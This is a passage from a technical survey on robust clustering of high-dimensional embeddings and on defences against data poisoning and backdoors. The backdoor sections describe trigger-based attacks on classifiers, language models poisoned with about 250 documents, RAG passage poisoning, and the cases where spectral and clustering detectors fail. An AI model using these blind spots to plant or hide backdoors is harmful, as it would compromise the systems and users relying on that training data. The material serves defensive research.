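These numbers again compare only objective values. Di Nuzzo and Farnè cite 2022 work by Álvarez-Esteban and García-Escudero that extends trimming to functional directional data, where each observation is a curve of directions. An embedding is a single direction, so results for such curves do not directly show how well trimming works on embeddings.

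## Worst-case guarantees for high-dimensional clustering

A worst-case guarantee covers every possible placement of the contaminated points, whereas a simulation tests a method only on the contamination it includes. The guarantee holds only under stated assumptions about the genuine data. The theory is most complete for a single cluster, where the task is to estimate one centre.

### The median in many dimensions

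Suppose a single cluster follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and 5% of the data is planted. In one dimension, the planted points shift the median most when they all lie on the same side of it. The median's error m then satisfies 0.95 · Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so m ≈ 0.066. The earlier example of two indistinguishable distributions implies that no estimate can guarantee a smaller error.

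In d dimensions, the coordinate-wise median can be wrong in every coordinate at once. Placing all the planted points at (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1) is enough to shift each coordinate of the estimate by 0.066, since 0.1 is greater than 0.066. The total error is then 0.066√d, or about 1.8 for d = 768. The planted points are 2.8 from the true centre and the genuine ones about 28, so a rule that removes distant points would not remove the planted ones.

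The Euclidean median does little better. Diakonikolas and Kane note that its error can also grow like ε√d when all the planted points lie in the same direction. A distant planted group pulls the estimate with strength ε. Once the estimate moves a distance r, the genuine points pull it back with strength of about (1 − ε)r/√(d + r²). For ε = 5% and d = 768, the two pulls balance at r ≈ 1.5.

Both medians have a breakdown point of 1/2, so a smaller share of contamination cannot make the error arbitrarily large. This guarantee still allows the error to grow with √d. An error of 1.8 can matter for clustering. If two clusters have centres 5 apart and the estimate of the first centre is off by 1.8 towards the second, the share of misplaced points in the second cluster rises from 0.6% to 5.6%.

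Tukey's median, which combines the medians along all directions, keeps the error at order ε in any dimension d, but it is NP-hard to compute in general. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an exhaustive method that reaches the same accuracy in time exponential in d.

### Spectral filtering

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced the first polynomial-time methods whose error does not grow with the dimension d. These methods rely on the fact that an algorithm needs to find only the planted points that together move the mean. Suppose 500 of 10,000 points are planted at distance 28 from the centre. They move the mean by 1.4 if they all lie in the same direction, but by only about 0.06 if their directions are random, because their effects nearly cancel.

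Planted points that share a direction also raise the variance along it. Let a share ε of the data have its mean at a distance Δ from the mean of the rest. The overall mean is then εΔ from the genuine mean and (1 − ε)Δ from the planted one. Along the line joining them, these offsets add

(1 − ε)(εΔ)² + ε((1 − ε)Δ)² = ε(1 − ε)Δ²

to the average variance within the two groups. The table shows the result for a tight planted group with ε = 5%. On clean data, the variance would be 1.

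| Distance Δ | Shift of the mean | Variance along the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.70 |
| 28 | 1.40 | 38.2 |

An adversary can therefore hide only a small shift in the mean. If the planted group adds at most λ to the variance in any direction, it moves the mean by at most √(ελ/(1 − ε)).

Spectral filtering uses this as a test:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current points.
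2. Find the direction v of largest variance, which is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance along v is no larger than clean data would allow, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the points that lie furthest from the mean along v, and go back to step 1.

PCA would keep the direction v as the most informative one, whereas the filter treats it as suspicious.

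The cutoff in step 4 depends on how quickly the tails of the genuine data fall off. For Gaussian data, the share of genuine points more than about 2t + 2 from the centre along v should be at most e^(−t²/2). The basic filter looks for a t at which the observed share is more than four times this bound, then removes every point beyond the corresponding distance. Fewer than a third of the removed points are genuine. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that such a t exists whenever the variance along v is too large and ε is small enough.

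In the last row of the table, the planted points are 26.6 from the overall mean along v, while almost all genuine points are within 6 of it. A single pass can therefore remove the whole planted group. Trimming by distance from the centre would miss this group.

A randomised filter works under weaker assumptions. It scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along v and sets all but the highest ε fraction of scores to zero. It then draws a random threshold between zero and the top score and removes the points that score above it. On average, each round removes at least as many planted points as genuine ones. Down-weighting points instead of removing them avoids the randomness but tends to be slower. Diakonikolas and Kane report that the randomised filter usually needs only a few rounds on real datasets with planted outliers. In the experiments of *Being Robust (in High Dimensions)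 Can Be Practical* (2017), the error of every earlier method grew with the dimension, while the filter's error was almost indistinguishable from ordinary sampling error.

### Error rates for one cluster

An adversary who can replace points can also do harm by deleting genuine ones. Deleting the top 5% of a standard normal sample moves its mean by 0.11 without raising the variance. The proofs therefore require the genuine data to be stable, meaning that deleting any share ε of it hardly changes the mean or the variance in any direction. Data with heavier tails are less stable, so the error is larger. The table gives the guarantees that Diakonikolas and Kane state for strong contamination. It omits constant factors throughout and logarithmic factors in the last column.

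| Assumption about the genuine data | Error | Error for ε = 5% | Points needed for d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance I, tails no heavier than Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 | d/ε² = 307,200 |
| Covariance I, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | d/ε^(3/2) ≈ 68,700 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.22σ | d/ε = 15,360 |

None of the errors depends on d. The weaker assumptions need fewer points because they promise less accuracy.

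The last rate arises because a distribution with standard deviation σ can have a fraction ε of its points at a distance of about σ/√ε from the rest. These points shift the mean by about σ√ε, and if the adversary deletes them, the remaining data contain no sign that they existed.

For each of these classes, the error is the best possible up to a constant. If the genuine data are exactly Gaussian, the theoretical limit is the smaller value ε, which a more elaborate filter reaches when the adversary can only add points. Under strong contamination, there is evidence from a restricted model of computation that no polynomial-time method reaches this limit.

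### Several clusters

The filter would not work on a whole collection, because genuine clusters also add variance. Two equal clusters with centres 5 apart add 6.25 to the variance along the line between them, by the formula above with ε = 1/2, so the filter would remove points from both. A method for several clusters has to separate them at least roughly before testing each one.

Jana, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees*, analyse a simple version of this approach. It is Lloyd's algorithm with the coordinate-wise median in place of the mean. Their theorem covers clusters whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let w be the share of the data in the smallest cluster and Δ the smallest distance between two centres. After seeing the data, the adversary may add points, up to a fraction h < 1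 of the size of the smallest cluster. This is nearly as many as the smallest-cluster limit allows. The theorem requires

(Δ/2σ) · √((1 − h)w/d) > C

for some constant C. It also requires a reasonable start, for example starting centres whose errors are all somewhat less than Δ/2. The method then returns k centres and a label for every point, without marking any as planted. From the second round on, the share of misplaced genuine points is, with high probability, at most about

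exp(−Δ²/(8σ²)),

and no method can achieve a faster rate.

For 100 equal clusters in 768 dimensions, with h = 1/2, the separation Δ must exceed 784Cσ, although 5σ would be enough to classify most points if the centres were known. The factor √d comes from the coordinate-wise median, whose error can add up over all coordinates. Jana and colleagues suggest projecting the data to k dimensions first, which should replace d by k in the condition, but they do not work out the details. The required separation also grows as the smallest cluster shrinks, and is about three times larger if that cluster is ten times smaller.

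Jana and colleagues also found a weakness in the coordinate version of k-medians, which assigns points by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Its boundaries differ from those of Euclidean distance, so it can misplace more points than necessary even without outliers and with centres close to the truth. In a two-dimensional example with known centres at (−5, 6) and (5, −6) and σ = 10, Manhattan distance misplaced 23.3% of points, compared with 21.8% for Euclidean distance. They therefore recommend using medians only to update the centres.

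They compared the new method with k-means and this version of k-medians on simulated data in up to 20 dimensions and on letters and digits described by 16 attributes each. In the real data, 300 items came from three classes, and up to 80 outliers came from other classes. The new method misplaced the fewest points in nearly all tests. On clean simulated data, k-means did very well, as expected, because a mean is more precise than a median when the data are normal.

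The theorem requires another method to choose the starting centres. A robust spectral method by Srivastava, Sarkar and Hanasusanto could supply them, but its guarantee assumes clusters of similar size. *A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models* (2024) provides both starting centres and a clustering method based on trimmed means. It allows heavy tails and adversarial outliers, and its guarantees are near-optimal when k and d are finite. This result is less informative when d is in the hundreds and k may be too.

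Work on robustly learning Gaussian mixtures, such as *Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians*, often aims instead to find a mixture whose overall distribution is close to that of the genuine data. Recovering cluster memberships requires separation between components, but Jana and colleagues point out that approximating the distribution does not, because one component can stand in for two that nearly coincide. A good approximation may therefore merge two overlapping clusters that the user wanted to keep apart.

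### Small changes to every point

Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, consider an adversary who can alter every point but cannot add new ones. In the main case, the adversary can change each coordinate of every vector by up to δ. With d = 768 dimensions and δ = 0.01, a point can move by up to 0.28, a large distance for an embedding of length 1.

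A change of at most δ in each coordinate can move a point by at most δ Σⱼ|vⱼ| along a unit vector v. For δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.01 when v lies along one coordinate axis and about 0.28 when v is spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, since the sum is then about 28. Let κ be the largest value of Σⱼ|vⱼ| over all unit vectors in a subspace. The change can then move a point's projection onto that subspace by at most κδ.

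The algorithm looks for a subspace with at most k dimensions that fits the data well and has a small κ. It projects the data onto this subspace, finds starting centres there with an approximate k-means method, and then runs Lloyd's algorithm with a robust estimate in place of the mean. If it finds no suitable subspace, it reports that the data are substantially poisoned. Under the theorem's assumptions, the user gets either an accurate clustering or a valid warning. The warning means that the changes, taken together, are at least comparable in size to the spread within the clusters, but it does not identify the altered points.

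For Gaussian clusters, the theorem requires centres to be at least

c · a · σ√(k/w), where a = (1 + κδ/σ)(1 + M/σ)^(2/3),

apart, times a logarithmic factor. Here σ² is the largest variance within a cluster in any direction, M is the length of the longest centre, and c is a constant above 200. When the algorithm returns a clustering, it misplaces at most a share of order 1/k² of the points, and its centres are accurate to about aσ.

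How useful this is depends on whether real data have a good subspace with a small κ. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs, after applying a cosine transform, which describes each image as a combination of coarse and fine patterns. For each colour channel, they found a 200-dimensional subspace that captured more than 99% of the signal, with κ between 19 and 21. The maximum for 1,024 dimensions is 32, so the improvement was moderate. There is less reason to expect a small κ in learned embeddings, because their coordinate axes usually have no special meaning.

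### When contamination can imitate a cluster

When an adversary can plant points that look like the smallest cluster, no algorithm can reliably identify the k genuine centres from the vectors alone. List-decodable estimation relaxes the task by letting the algorithm return more than k candidates, with the guarantee that every genuine centre is close to at least one of them.

The necessary list length depends on how many convincing false clusters the adversary can add. If genuine clusters can be as small as a share w of the data, an adversary who contaminates a share ε can form up to ε/w false clusters of that size, rounded down. For example, with 10 genuine clusters, the smallest holding 1% of the data, and 5% contamination, the adversary can add five false clusters, so the list may need 15 entries.

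Earlier work applied list-decodable mean estimation, which looks for one cluster at a time and treats all other data as contamination. For a cluster with 1% of the data, the other 99% counts as contamination, and the list of candidate means may need around 100 entries because the data could consist of 100 equally plausible groups. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) shortens the list by using the fact that most of the data belongs to clusters. Its algorithm partially separates the data, then applies list-decodable mean estimation repeatedly at different scales. It achieves the best possible order of error for each genuine centre with as few extra entries as possible, and its guarantees are strongest when the clusters are well separated.

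Choosing the genuine centres from the list requires information from outside the vectors. If the clusters are well separated, one verified member of each genuine cluster is enough, since the nearest candidate must be the right one. Another option is a random sample from a trusted source. Among 500 trusted points, a cluster with 1% of the genuine data would have five members on average and a 0.7% chance of having none. A candidate with no trusted points nearby is therefore suspect, unless its topic is newer than the sample. Account records and timestamps can also help.

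Reading some of the items near each candidate is practical with 15 candidates, but not when the data are private, as in Clio. It may also miss a planted group if each of its items looks ordinary.

### The assumptions applied to embeddings

Every cluster of unit-length embeddings has bounded variance, so the weakest assumption in the table of error rates always holds. But the resulting bound may be no better than what fixed length already guarantees. For example, the earlier diffuse cluster has a centre of length 0.7 and a total variance of 0.51. If 5% of it is planted, the ordinary mean moves by at most 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.085.

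If the variance is spread evenly over 768 directions, σ is about 0.026 and the filter's bound σ√ε is 0.006, ignoring the constant. This is much smaller than the trivial bound of 0.085. But if a tenth of the variance lies along one direction, σ rises to 0.23 and the filter's bound to 0.05, so a constant factor of 2 would make it worse than the trivial bound. Estimates of how variance is distributed within clusters of real embeddings would therefore be more useful than the dimension for judging the value of filtering.

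If the covariance is unknown, the filter also has to distinguish a direction in which genuine points vary widely from one that planted points have stretched. For Gaussian data, one can first estimate the covariance robustly. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the covariance of centred data is the mean of the matrices xxᵀ, so the filter can treat these matrices as vectors with d² entries. The method starts from a rough upper bound on the covariance and improves it in rounds. It relies on the fact that a normal distribution's covariance determines its fourth moments, which may not be true of clusters of embeddings. By the same rule for sample size, it would also require about d²/ε² points, or 236 million for d = 768 and ε = 5%.

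Even with a known covariance, many clusters are too small. For 10,000 clean Gaussian points in 768 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the largest sample variance in any direction is about 1.6. For 100 points, it is about 14, so the filter has to tolerate variance far above the true value of 1. Contamination may not be the main concern in a cluster that small, because sampling error alone puts its mean about 2.8 from the true centre. For Gaussian clusters, the sharper result by Awasthi and colleagues relies on at least d³ points per cluster, or about 453 million for d = 768.

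Many sets of embeddings also do not meet the separation conditions. If a cluster's variance is the same in every direction, σ√d is the typical distance from a member to its centre, about 0.71 in the diffuse example. For 100 equal clusters and h = 1/2, the condition of Jana and colleagues then requires centres more than 20C apart. Centres of length 0.7 can be at most 1.4 apart, so the theorem applies only if C is below 0.07. The condition of Awasthi and colleagues fails by a wider margin, because it requires centres about 95 apart even for two equal clusters and δ = 0. Such constants are usually much larger than the algorithms need in practice, so a method may still work when its condition fails, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

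Filtering is faster than some of the other methods. Finding the leading direction takes repeated passes over the data, each with about nd multiplications, or 7.7 million for 10,000 embeddings with d = 768. The convex-programming alternative described by Diakonikolas and Kane needs only stability but relies on the ellipsoid algorithm, which is slow. The filter can therefore serve as a quick check within clusters found by another method. Defences against backdoored training data use a similar spectral test. The filter still requires an upper limit on ε and a value for the variance of clean data.

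## Using clusters to find poisoned data

Defences against backdoors use clustering to find contamination, whereas the methods so far try to keep it out of the clusters. In a typical attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds a sticker, called the trigger, to some pictures of stop signs, labels them as speed limit signs and adds them to the training data. The trained model classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. Routine tests miss the backdoor because their images do not contain the trigger.

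The defender hopes that the poisoned examples stand out among the vectors that the trained model assigns to its own training data. This depends on three assumptions:

1. Training on the poison makes the model represent poisoned examples differently from genuine examples with the same label.
2. The poisoned examples change in a similar way, so their vectors lie together.
3. They are a minority of the examples with that label.

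If all the assumptions hold, the defender can find the poisoned data by splitting the class into two clusters or by looking along the class's direction of greatest variance. Each assumption has failed in some experiments.

### Activation clustering

An early version of this defence comes from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. It has five steps:

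1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the values in its last hidden layer for every training example.
3. Separate these vectors by class and reduce them to about ten dimensions.
4. Run k-means with k = 2 on each class.
5. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poison.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the split separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.97% accuracy. Applying the same procedure to the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so the separation depended largely on the trained network's representations. The attack had, for example, added a small trigger pattern to images of 9s and labeled them as 0s. Chen and colleagues argue that the vector of such an image still reflects the features of a 9, together with the trigger, whereas a genuine 0 has neither.

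They also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to see whether k-means would separate the digits instead of the poison. It still found the poison, with over 99.8% accuracy. They argue that a network trained to give three digits the same label does not need to learn the differences between them. This advantage may not carry over to encoders trained without labels, which can preserve many differences within what a user would call one group.

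The last step is harder, because k-means with k = 2 returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to judge the result:

- **Relative size.** In a class with 15% poison, the smaller cluster held about 15% of the images. Clean classes usually split more evenly, but the most uneven split was 70/30.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well separated the two clusters are. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly.
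- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. If most of them get a label other than their own, the cluster is probably poison.

Reclassification worked best, but it requires training another model. For each removed cluster, the method divides the number of examples that kept their label by the number that moved to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

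The silhouette score is worse at detecting poison when the model has never trained on it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that work on ordinary models even though nobody planted them. Sets of clean images and sets that also contained images with triggers had overlapping silhouette scores, and many clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. A model that has never trained on the poison is less likely to have learned a separate representation for it.

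Even after such training, a faint trigger can leave the groups mixed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single changed pixel in images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a class's direction of greatest variance instead of splitting the class. They apply essentially one pass of the spectral filter from the previous section, but remove a fixed number of examples, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones. They then retrain the network.

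CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the attacks added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In the hardest of the main tests, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. In most other tests, it missed ten or fewer. The filter also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class to increase its natural variation. Like activation clustering, it failed when applied to raw pixels.

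The formula for added variance explains when the poison determines the leading direction. Poison that makes up a share ε of the class and lies at distance Δ from the genuine examples adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. If the natural variance in the leading direction is σ², the added variance matches it when

Δ = σ/√(ε(1 − ε)).

Tran and colleagues report statistics that let us check this on learned representations. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the formula requires a shift of 3.5σ. Disguised planes labelled as birds were about 4.0σ from the genuine birds, and disguised cars labelled as cats were about 5.6σ from the genuine cats. Both shifts were therefore large enough to make the poison the leading direction of variance, though only narrowly for the planes.

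Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated almost completely if Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² now bounds the variance of both groups in every direction. For ε = 5%, this means a shift of at least 11σ, more than twice the 4.6σ at which the variances match. The proof applies to any two groups that meet the condition, but it does not establish that training on poisoned data will produce such a shift.

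### SPECTRE

The spectral test can miss poison that lies far from the genuine examples in a direction with little natural variation. Suppose a class has standard deviation 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of its examples are poison lying 8 units away in the second direction. The poison raises the variance there from about 1 to 4, but the test uses the direction with the most variance, which is still the first, at about 100.

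*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that poison often hides in such directions. Its defence first whitens the data, rescaling it so that the genuine examples have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, the whole dataset, poison included, would then have a variance of 1 in the first direction and about 4 in the second, so the poison would stand out.

Whitening requires the covariance of the genuine data, which the defender does not know. Using the covariance of the whole class would give every direction variance 1, including the one with the poison, so variance would no longer reveal it. SPECTRE therefore estimates the mean and covariance robustly, with a filter like those described in the previous section. After whitening, it scores examples along several high-variance directions at once and removes the highest-scoring ones.

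The robust estimate again needs on the order of d²/ε² points, but the CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions and only 5,000 clean examples per class. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the dimension with ordinary PCA. Keeping too few directions may discard the one that contains the poison, while keeping too many makes the covariance estimate unreliable. Keeping 20 directions in every test removed 77% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. A rule that chose the number separately for each dataset removed 98% on average and 87% in the worst case.

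The next table shows how often the attack still succeeded after each defence removed examples and the researchers retrained the model. In the split attack, each poisoned training image has one of three changed pixels, and test images have all three. This weakens the assumption that poisoned examples change in the same way.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | 2-means | SPECTRE |
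|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| Split, three pixels | 500 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| Split, three pixels | 250 | 91% | 37% | 91% | 0% |
| Split, three pixels | 125 | 62% | 35% | 55% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images and a single pixel, the attack succeeded more often after the two older defences than without any defence. For spectral signatures, Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the removal of genuine images, which leaves the poison with a larger share of the class. The comparison is somewhat unfair to 2-means because, although the researchers specified which cluster to use, they removed a fixed number of images from it at random.

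In tests, SPECTRE removed more poisoned images when it whitened with the robust covariance estimate. For the split attack with 250 poisoned images, it removed 245 with the robust estimate, 119 with the ordinary covariance, and none without whitening.

These results depend on the defender supplying the share of poison, which the experiments set to the true value. All the tests used CIFAR-10.

### When poison is no longer a minority

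Tamang (2026) combined the two 2018 methods in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* and tested the combination on CIFAR-10 and on small chest X-rays with two labels. The attack placed a white 3 × 3 square near the corner of some images and changed their labels to the target class. Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set and trained five models for each setting.

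2-means always returns two clusters, so a rule that flags the smaller one will flag part of every clean class. Tamang's size guard limits this by flagging the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. The combined score is half of an example's spectral rank within its class, plus half a point if the clustering flags the example.

In the table, AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance level. The share of the target class follows from the class sizes.

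| Data | Poison, all data | Poison, target class | Spectral AUROC | Poison flagged by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

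In the last row, both detectors failed, although the backdoor worked on 97% of test images with the trigger. Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the data, so adding poison equal to 10% of the data to one class makes half of that class poison. If k-means separates the two halves, neither is small enough to pass the size guard. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated them, but confirmed that the clustering flagged no images.

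Tamang does not explain why the spectral method fails, but the position of the class mean may be the reason. When half the class is poisoned, the mean lies midway between the poisoned and genuine examples. Both groups are then equally far from the mean along the line joining them, so the spectral score, which is based on that distance, does not separate them. When a third of the class is poisoned, the poisoned examples are only twice as far from the mean as the genuine ones. This explanation fits the falling scores in the table, but confirming it would require the vectors themselves.

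The size guard also let through some false alarms. In two of the five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, the clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, for reasons Tamang does not know. The counts are consistent with a single class of 5,000 images splitting about 65/35 in one run and 70/30 in the other, just uneven enough to pass the guard. Chen and colleagues also saw 70/30 splits in clean classes, so lowering the threshold to 25% would probably prevent many such errors. But it would also miss the X-ray class with 28% poison.

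Requiring both detectors to agree is not a reliable solution. In the one X-ray run for which Tamang reports the result, clustering alone found all the poison without false alarms, while requiring agreement found only 62% of it.

The study used one conspicuous trigger and did not test an attacker who adapts to the detectors. Poisoned and clean data are not guaranteed to separate when the attacker knows the defence.

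### Poison without a trigger

The assumption that poison changes the representation is weakest when the poisoned inputs look normal. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied models that turn a written description into Python code. The attack used no trigger phrase. It replaced secure code in the training data with insecure code that did the same job, and left the description unchanged.

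Improta fine-tuned three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, on about 1,200 examples, of which 0% to 20% were poisoned. The spectral test used the output of each model's encoder, the part that processes the description. Poisoned descriptions look like any others, so the encoder has little to distinguish them by. The results suggest that it also learned little during fine-tuning about which kinds of description go with insecure code.

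The study measures detection by the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the poison and raises few false alarms. The best spectral score was 0.34, for CodeT5+ with 20% poison, while flagging every example would score 0.33. Half of the examples the spectral method flagged were poisoned, but it found only a quarter of the poison. With 5% poison, the best spectral score was 0.19.

Activation clustering did little better. Its best score was 0.40, for AST-T5 at a 20% poisoning rate, and its results varied greatly with the methods used for dimension reduction and clustering. On clean data, one combination of methods wrongly flagged 1% of the examples and another flagged 61%.

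Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, performed best in the study, with an F1 score of 0.70 at 20% poison and 0.40 at 5%. It inspects the part of the example that the attacker changed and does not use embeddings. Improta did not test SPECTRE, but its rescaling of the encoder's output would not help if that output contains no trace of the poison.

### A few hundred documents

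Poisoned data becomes harder to detect as its share of the dataset falls, but the attack may not become harder to carry out. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. A successfully backdoored model produces gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

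With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The same pattern held in smaller experiments where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning experiments where it made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

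For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The table shows the added variance, calculated with the formula, for this and other shares, using the share of tokens as if it were the share of documents. It also shows the shift that the proof by Tran and colleagues requires.

| Share of poison | Shift that matches natural variance | Shift required by the proof |
|---|---|---|
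| 5% | 4.6σ | 11σ |
| 1% | 10σ | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 32σ | 77σ |
| 0.0035% (600 million parameters) | 169σ | 414σ |
| 0.00016% (13 billion parameters) | 791σ | 1,936σ |

A shift of hundreds of standard deviations is implausible, and usually impossible for embeddings of length 1. If σ is 0.1, even poison on the opposite side of the sphere must make up about 0.25% of the data to match the natural variance. The defender would therefore have to narrow the search to groups of at most 100,000 documents before 250 poisoned ones could determine the leading direction.

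This narrowing is easy for classifiers because the labels already divide the data. The 250 poisoned images that Tran and colleagues used were about 0.5% of all CIFAR-10 training images but almost 5% of their class. Text for training language models usually has no such labels. A defender could cluster it by topic first, but this works only if the poisoned documents end up in the same cluster. Documents made mostly of random tokens probably would, because they resemble each other more than they resemble normal text, but poison written as ordinary prose on many subjects might be spread across several clusters.

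When the share of poison is very small, checking each document's distance from the centre can work better than looking for a leading direction. Suppose a group follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in all 768 directions. A shift of 11σ increases a poisoned document's typical squared distance from the centre by about three standard deviations of that squared distance, whatever the share of poison. A shift of this size is detectable from the leading direction only if the share exceeds about 0.8%. But real clusters vary much more in some directions than in others, and genuine outliers in a large collection would cause many false alarms.

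### A clean encoder and a poisoned collection

An encoder can be clean even if the documents it embeds are poisoned. This is usually the case in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system embeds a question, finds the stored passages with the nearest embeddings, and passes them to a language model as source material. An attacker who can add passages to the collection may want the model to repeat a false answer.

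Here, the encoder never trained on the poisoned passages, so there is no reason to expect its training to make their embeddings distinctive. The embeddings may still lie close together, because each passage must be near a question's embedding to affect the answer, and several passages that make the same false claim are likely to resemble each other. TrustRAG, a 2025 retrieval filter, clusters the embeddings of retrieved documents to find such groups.

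The system retrieves both genuine and planted passages because they are close to the question, so closeness alone can't identify the poison. Any two embeddings that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the question have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other, whether they are planted or genuine. The filter therefore has to detect that the planted passages are more alike than this. But ten news sites that reprint the same agency report would also form a tight cluster.

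The share of poison among the retrieved passages can also be very different from its share of the collection. Five planted passages in a million are 0.0005% of the data. If the system retrieves ten passages and all five are among them, they make up half of the filter's input, and the smaller cluster may be the genuine one. If there is only one planted passage, it doesn't form a group.

### Repairing a poisoned encoder

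Robust clustering can limit the effect of bad vectors on the centres, but it does not change the encoder that produced those vectors. Suppose a backdoored encoder gives every message containing a certain phrase the embedding of a harmless question about cooking. The clusters may then be tight and well separated, and trimming or filtering will have nothing to remove, because the vectors match those of genuine cooking questions.

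Removing the backdoor requires changing the model. Tran and colleagues deleted the suspicious examples and retrained it from scratch. Chen and colleagues found it faster to relabel the poisoned examples correctly and continue training the model on them. On handwritten digits, this took 14 passes through the corrected examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses spectral signatures and activation clustering as the first stage of a defense for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each participant flags suspicious examples and trains a small generator to imitate them. The server combines the generators, produces artificial examples, and trains the shared model to favor no particular answer on them while keeping its answers on clean reference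 examples. The paper reports that this reduced the attack success rate to as low as 3.9%, with over 91% accuracy on normal images.

All these repairs require finding poison in the training data, which may not be possible if the user downloaded the encoder. Abbasi and colleagues note that attackers can publish compromised encoders or alter a model's weights directly. Such attacks may leave no trace in the user's data, and the backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

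A second encoder from a trusted source can be used to check the same inputs independently. It would probably place a stop sign with a sticker near other stop signs, which conflicts with the label "speed limit". Without labels, the user can still look for inputs whose nearest neighbours differ greatly between the two encoders. Some differences will be harmless, since no two encoders capture exactly the same similarities. Checking labels this way is less useful against poisoned images whose labels look correct, a type of attack that Hayase and colleagues also tested.

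A small clean sample helps to set the thresholds for these methods, which would otherwise be guesses. Chen and colleagues suggest using one to measure the silhouette score of clean data. It can also show how unevenly clean classes split and how much variance to expect in each direction. If the sample is large enough to estimate the clean covariance, that estimate can replace the robust one in SPECTRE. A few hundred examples are enough for this only after the number of dimensions has been greatly reduced. The sample is unlikely to contain the trigger, so a model that performs well on it may still have a backdoor.

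## Tests on learned embeddings

Studies that test robust clustering methods on learned embeddings with adversarial contamination are hard to find. Cinà, Villani and their colleagues attacked embeddings, but they mostly targeted standard clustering algorithms. Researchers have mainly tested trimming, capped losses and block medians on simulated data, pixels and tables of measurements, as in the comparison between COMET and robust continuous clustering.

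The closest work is Anderson and Phillips (2025), *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, which tests robust estimates of a single mean, including on embeddings from language, image and word-embedding models. It focuses on data with more dimensions than points, which is common within a cluster of embeddings. A standard spectral filter flags data as contaminated when the largest variance exceeds 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.45 for ε = 5%. Small clean samples far exceed this threshold (the earlier figure was about 14 for 100 points in 768 dimensions), so the filter would keep removing genuine points. For n points in d dimensions, Anderson and Phillips correct the threshold with a term in √(d/n), which becomes negligible when n is much larger than d.

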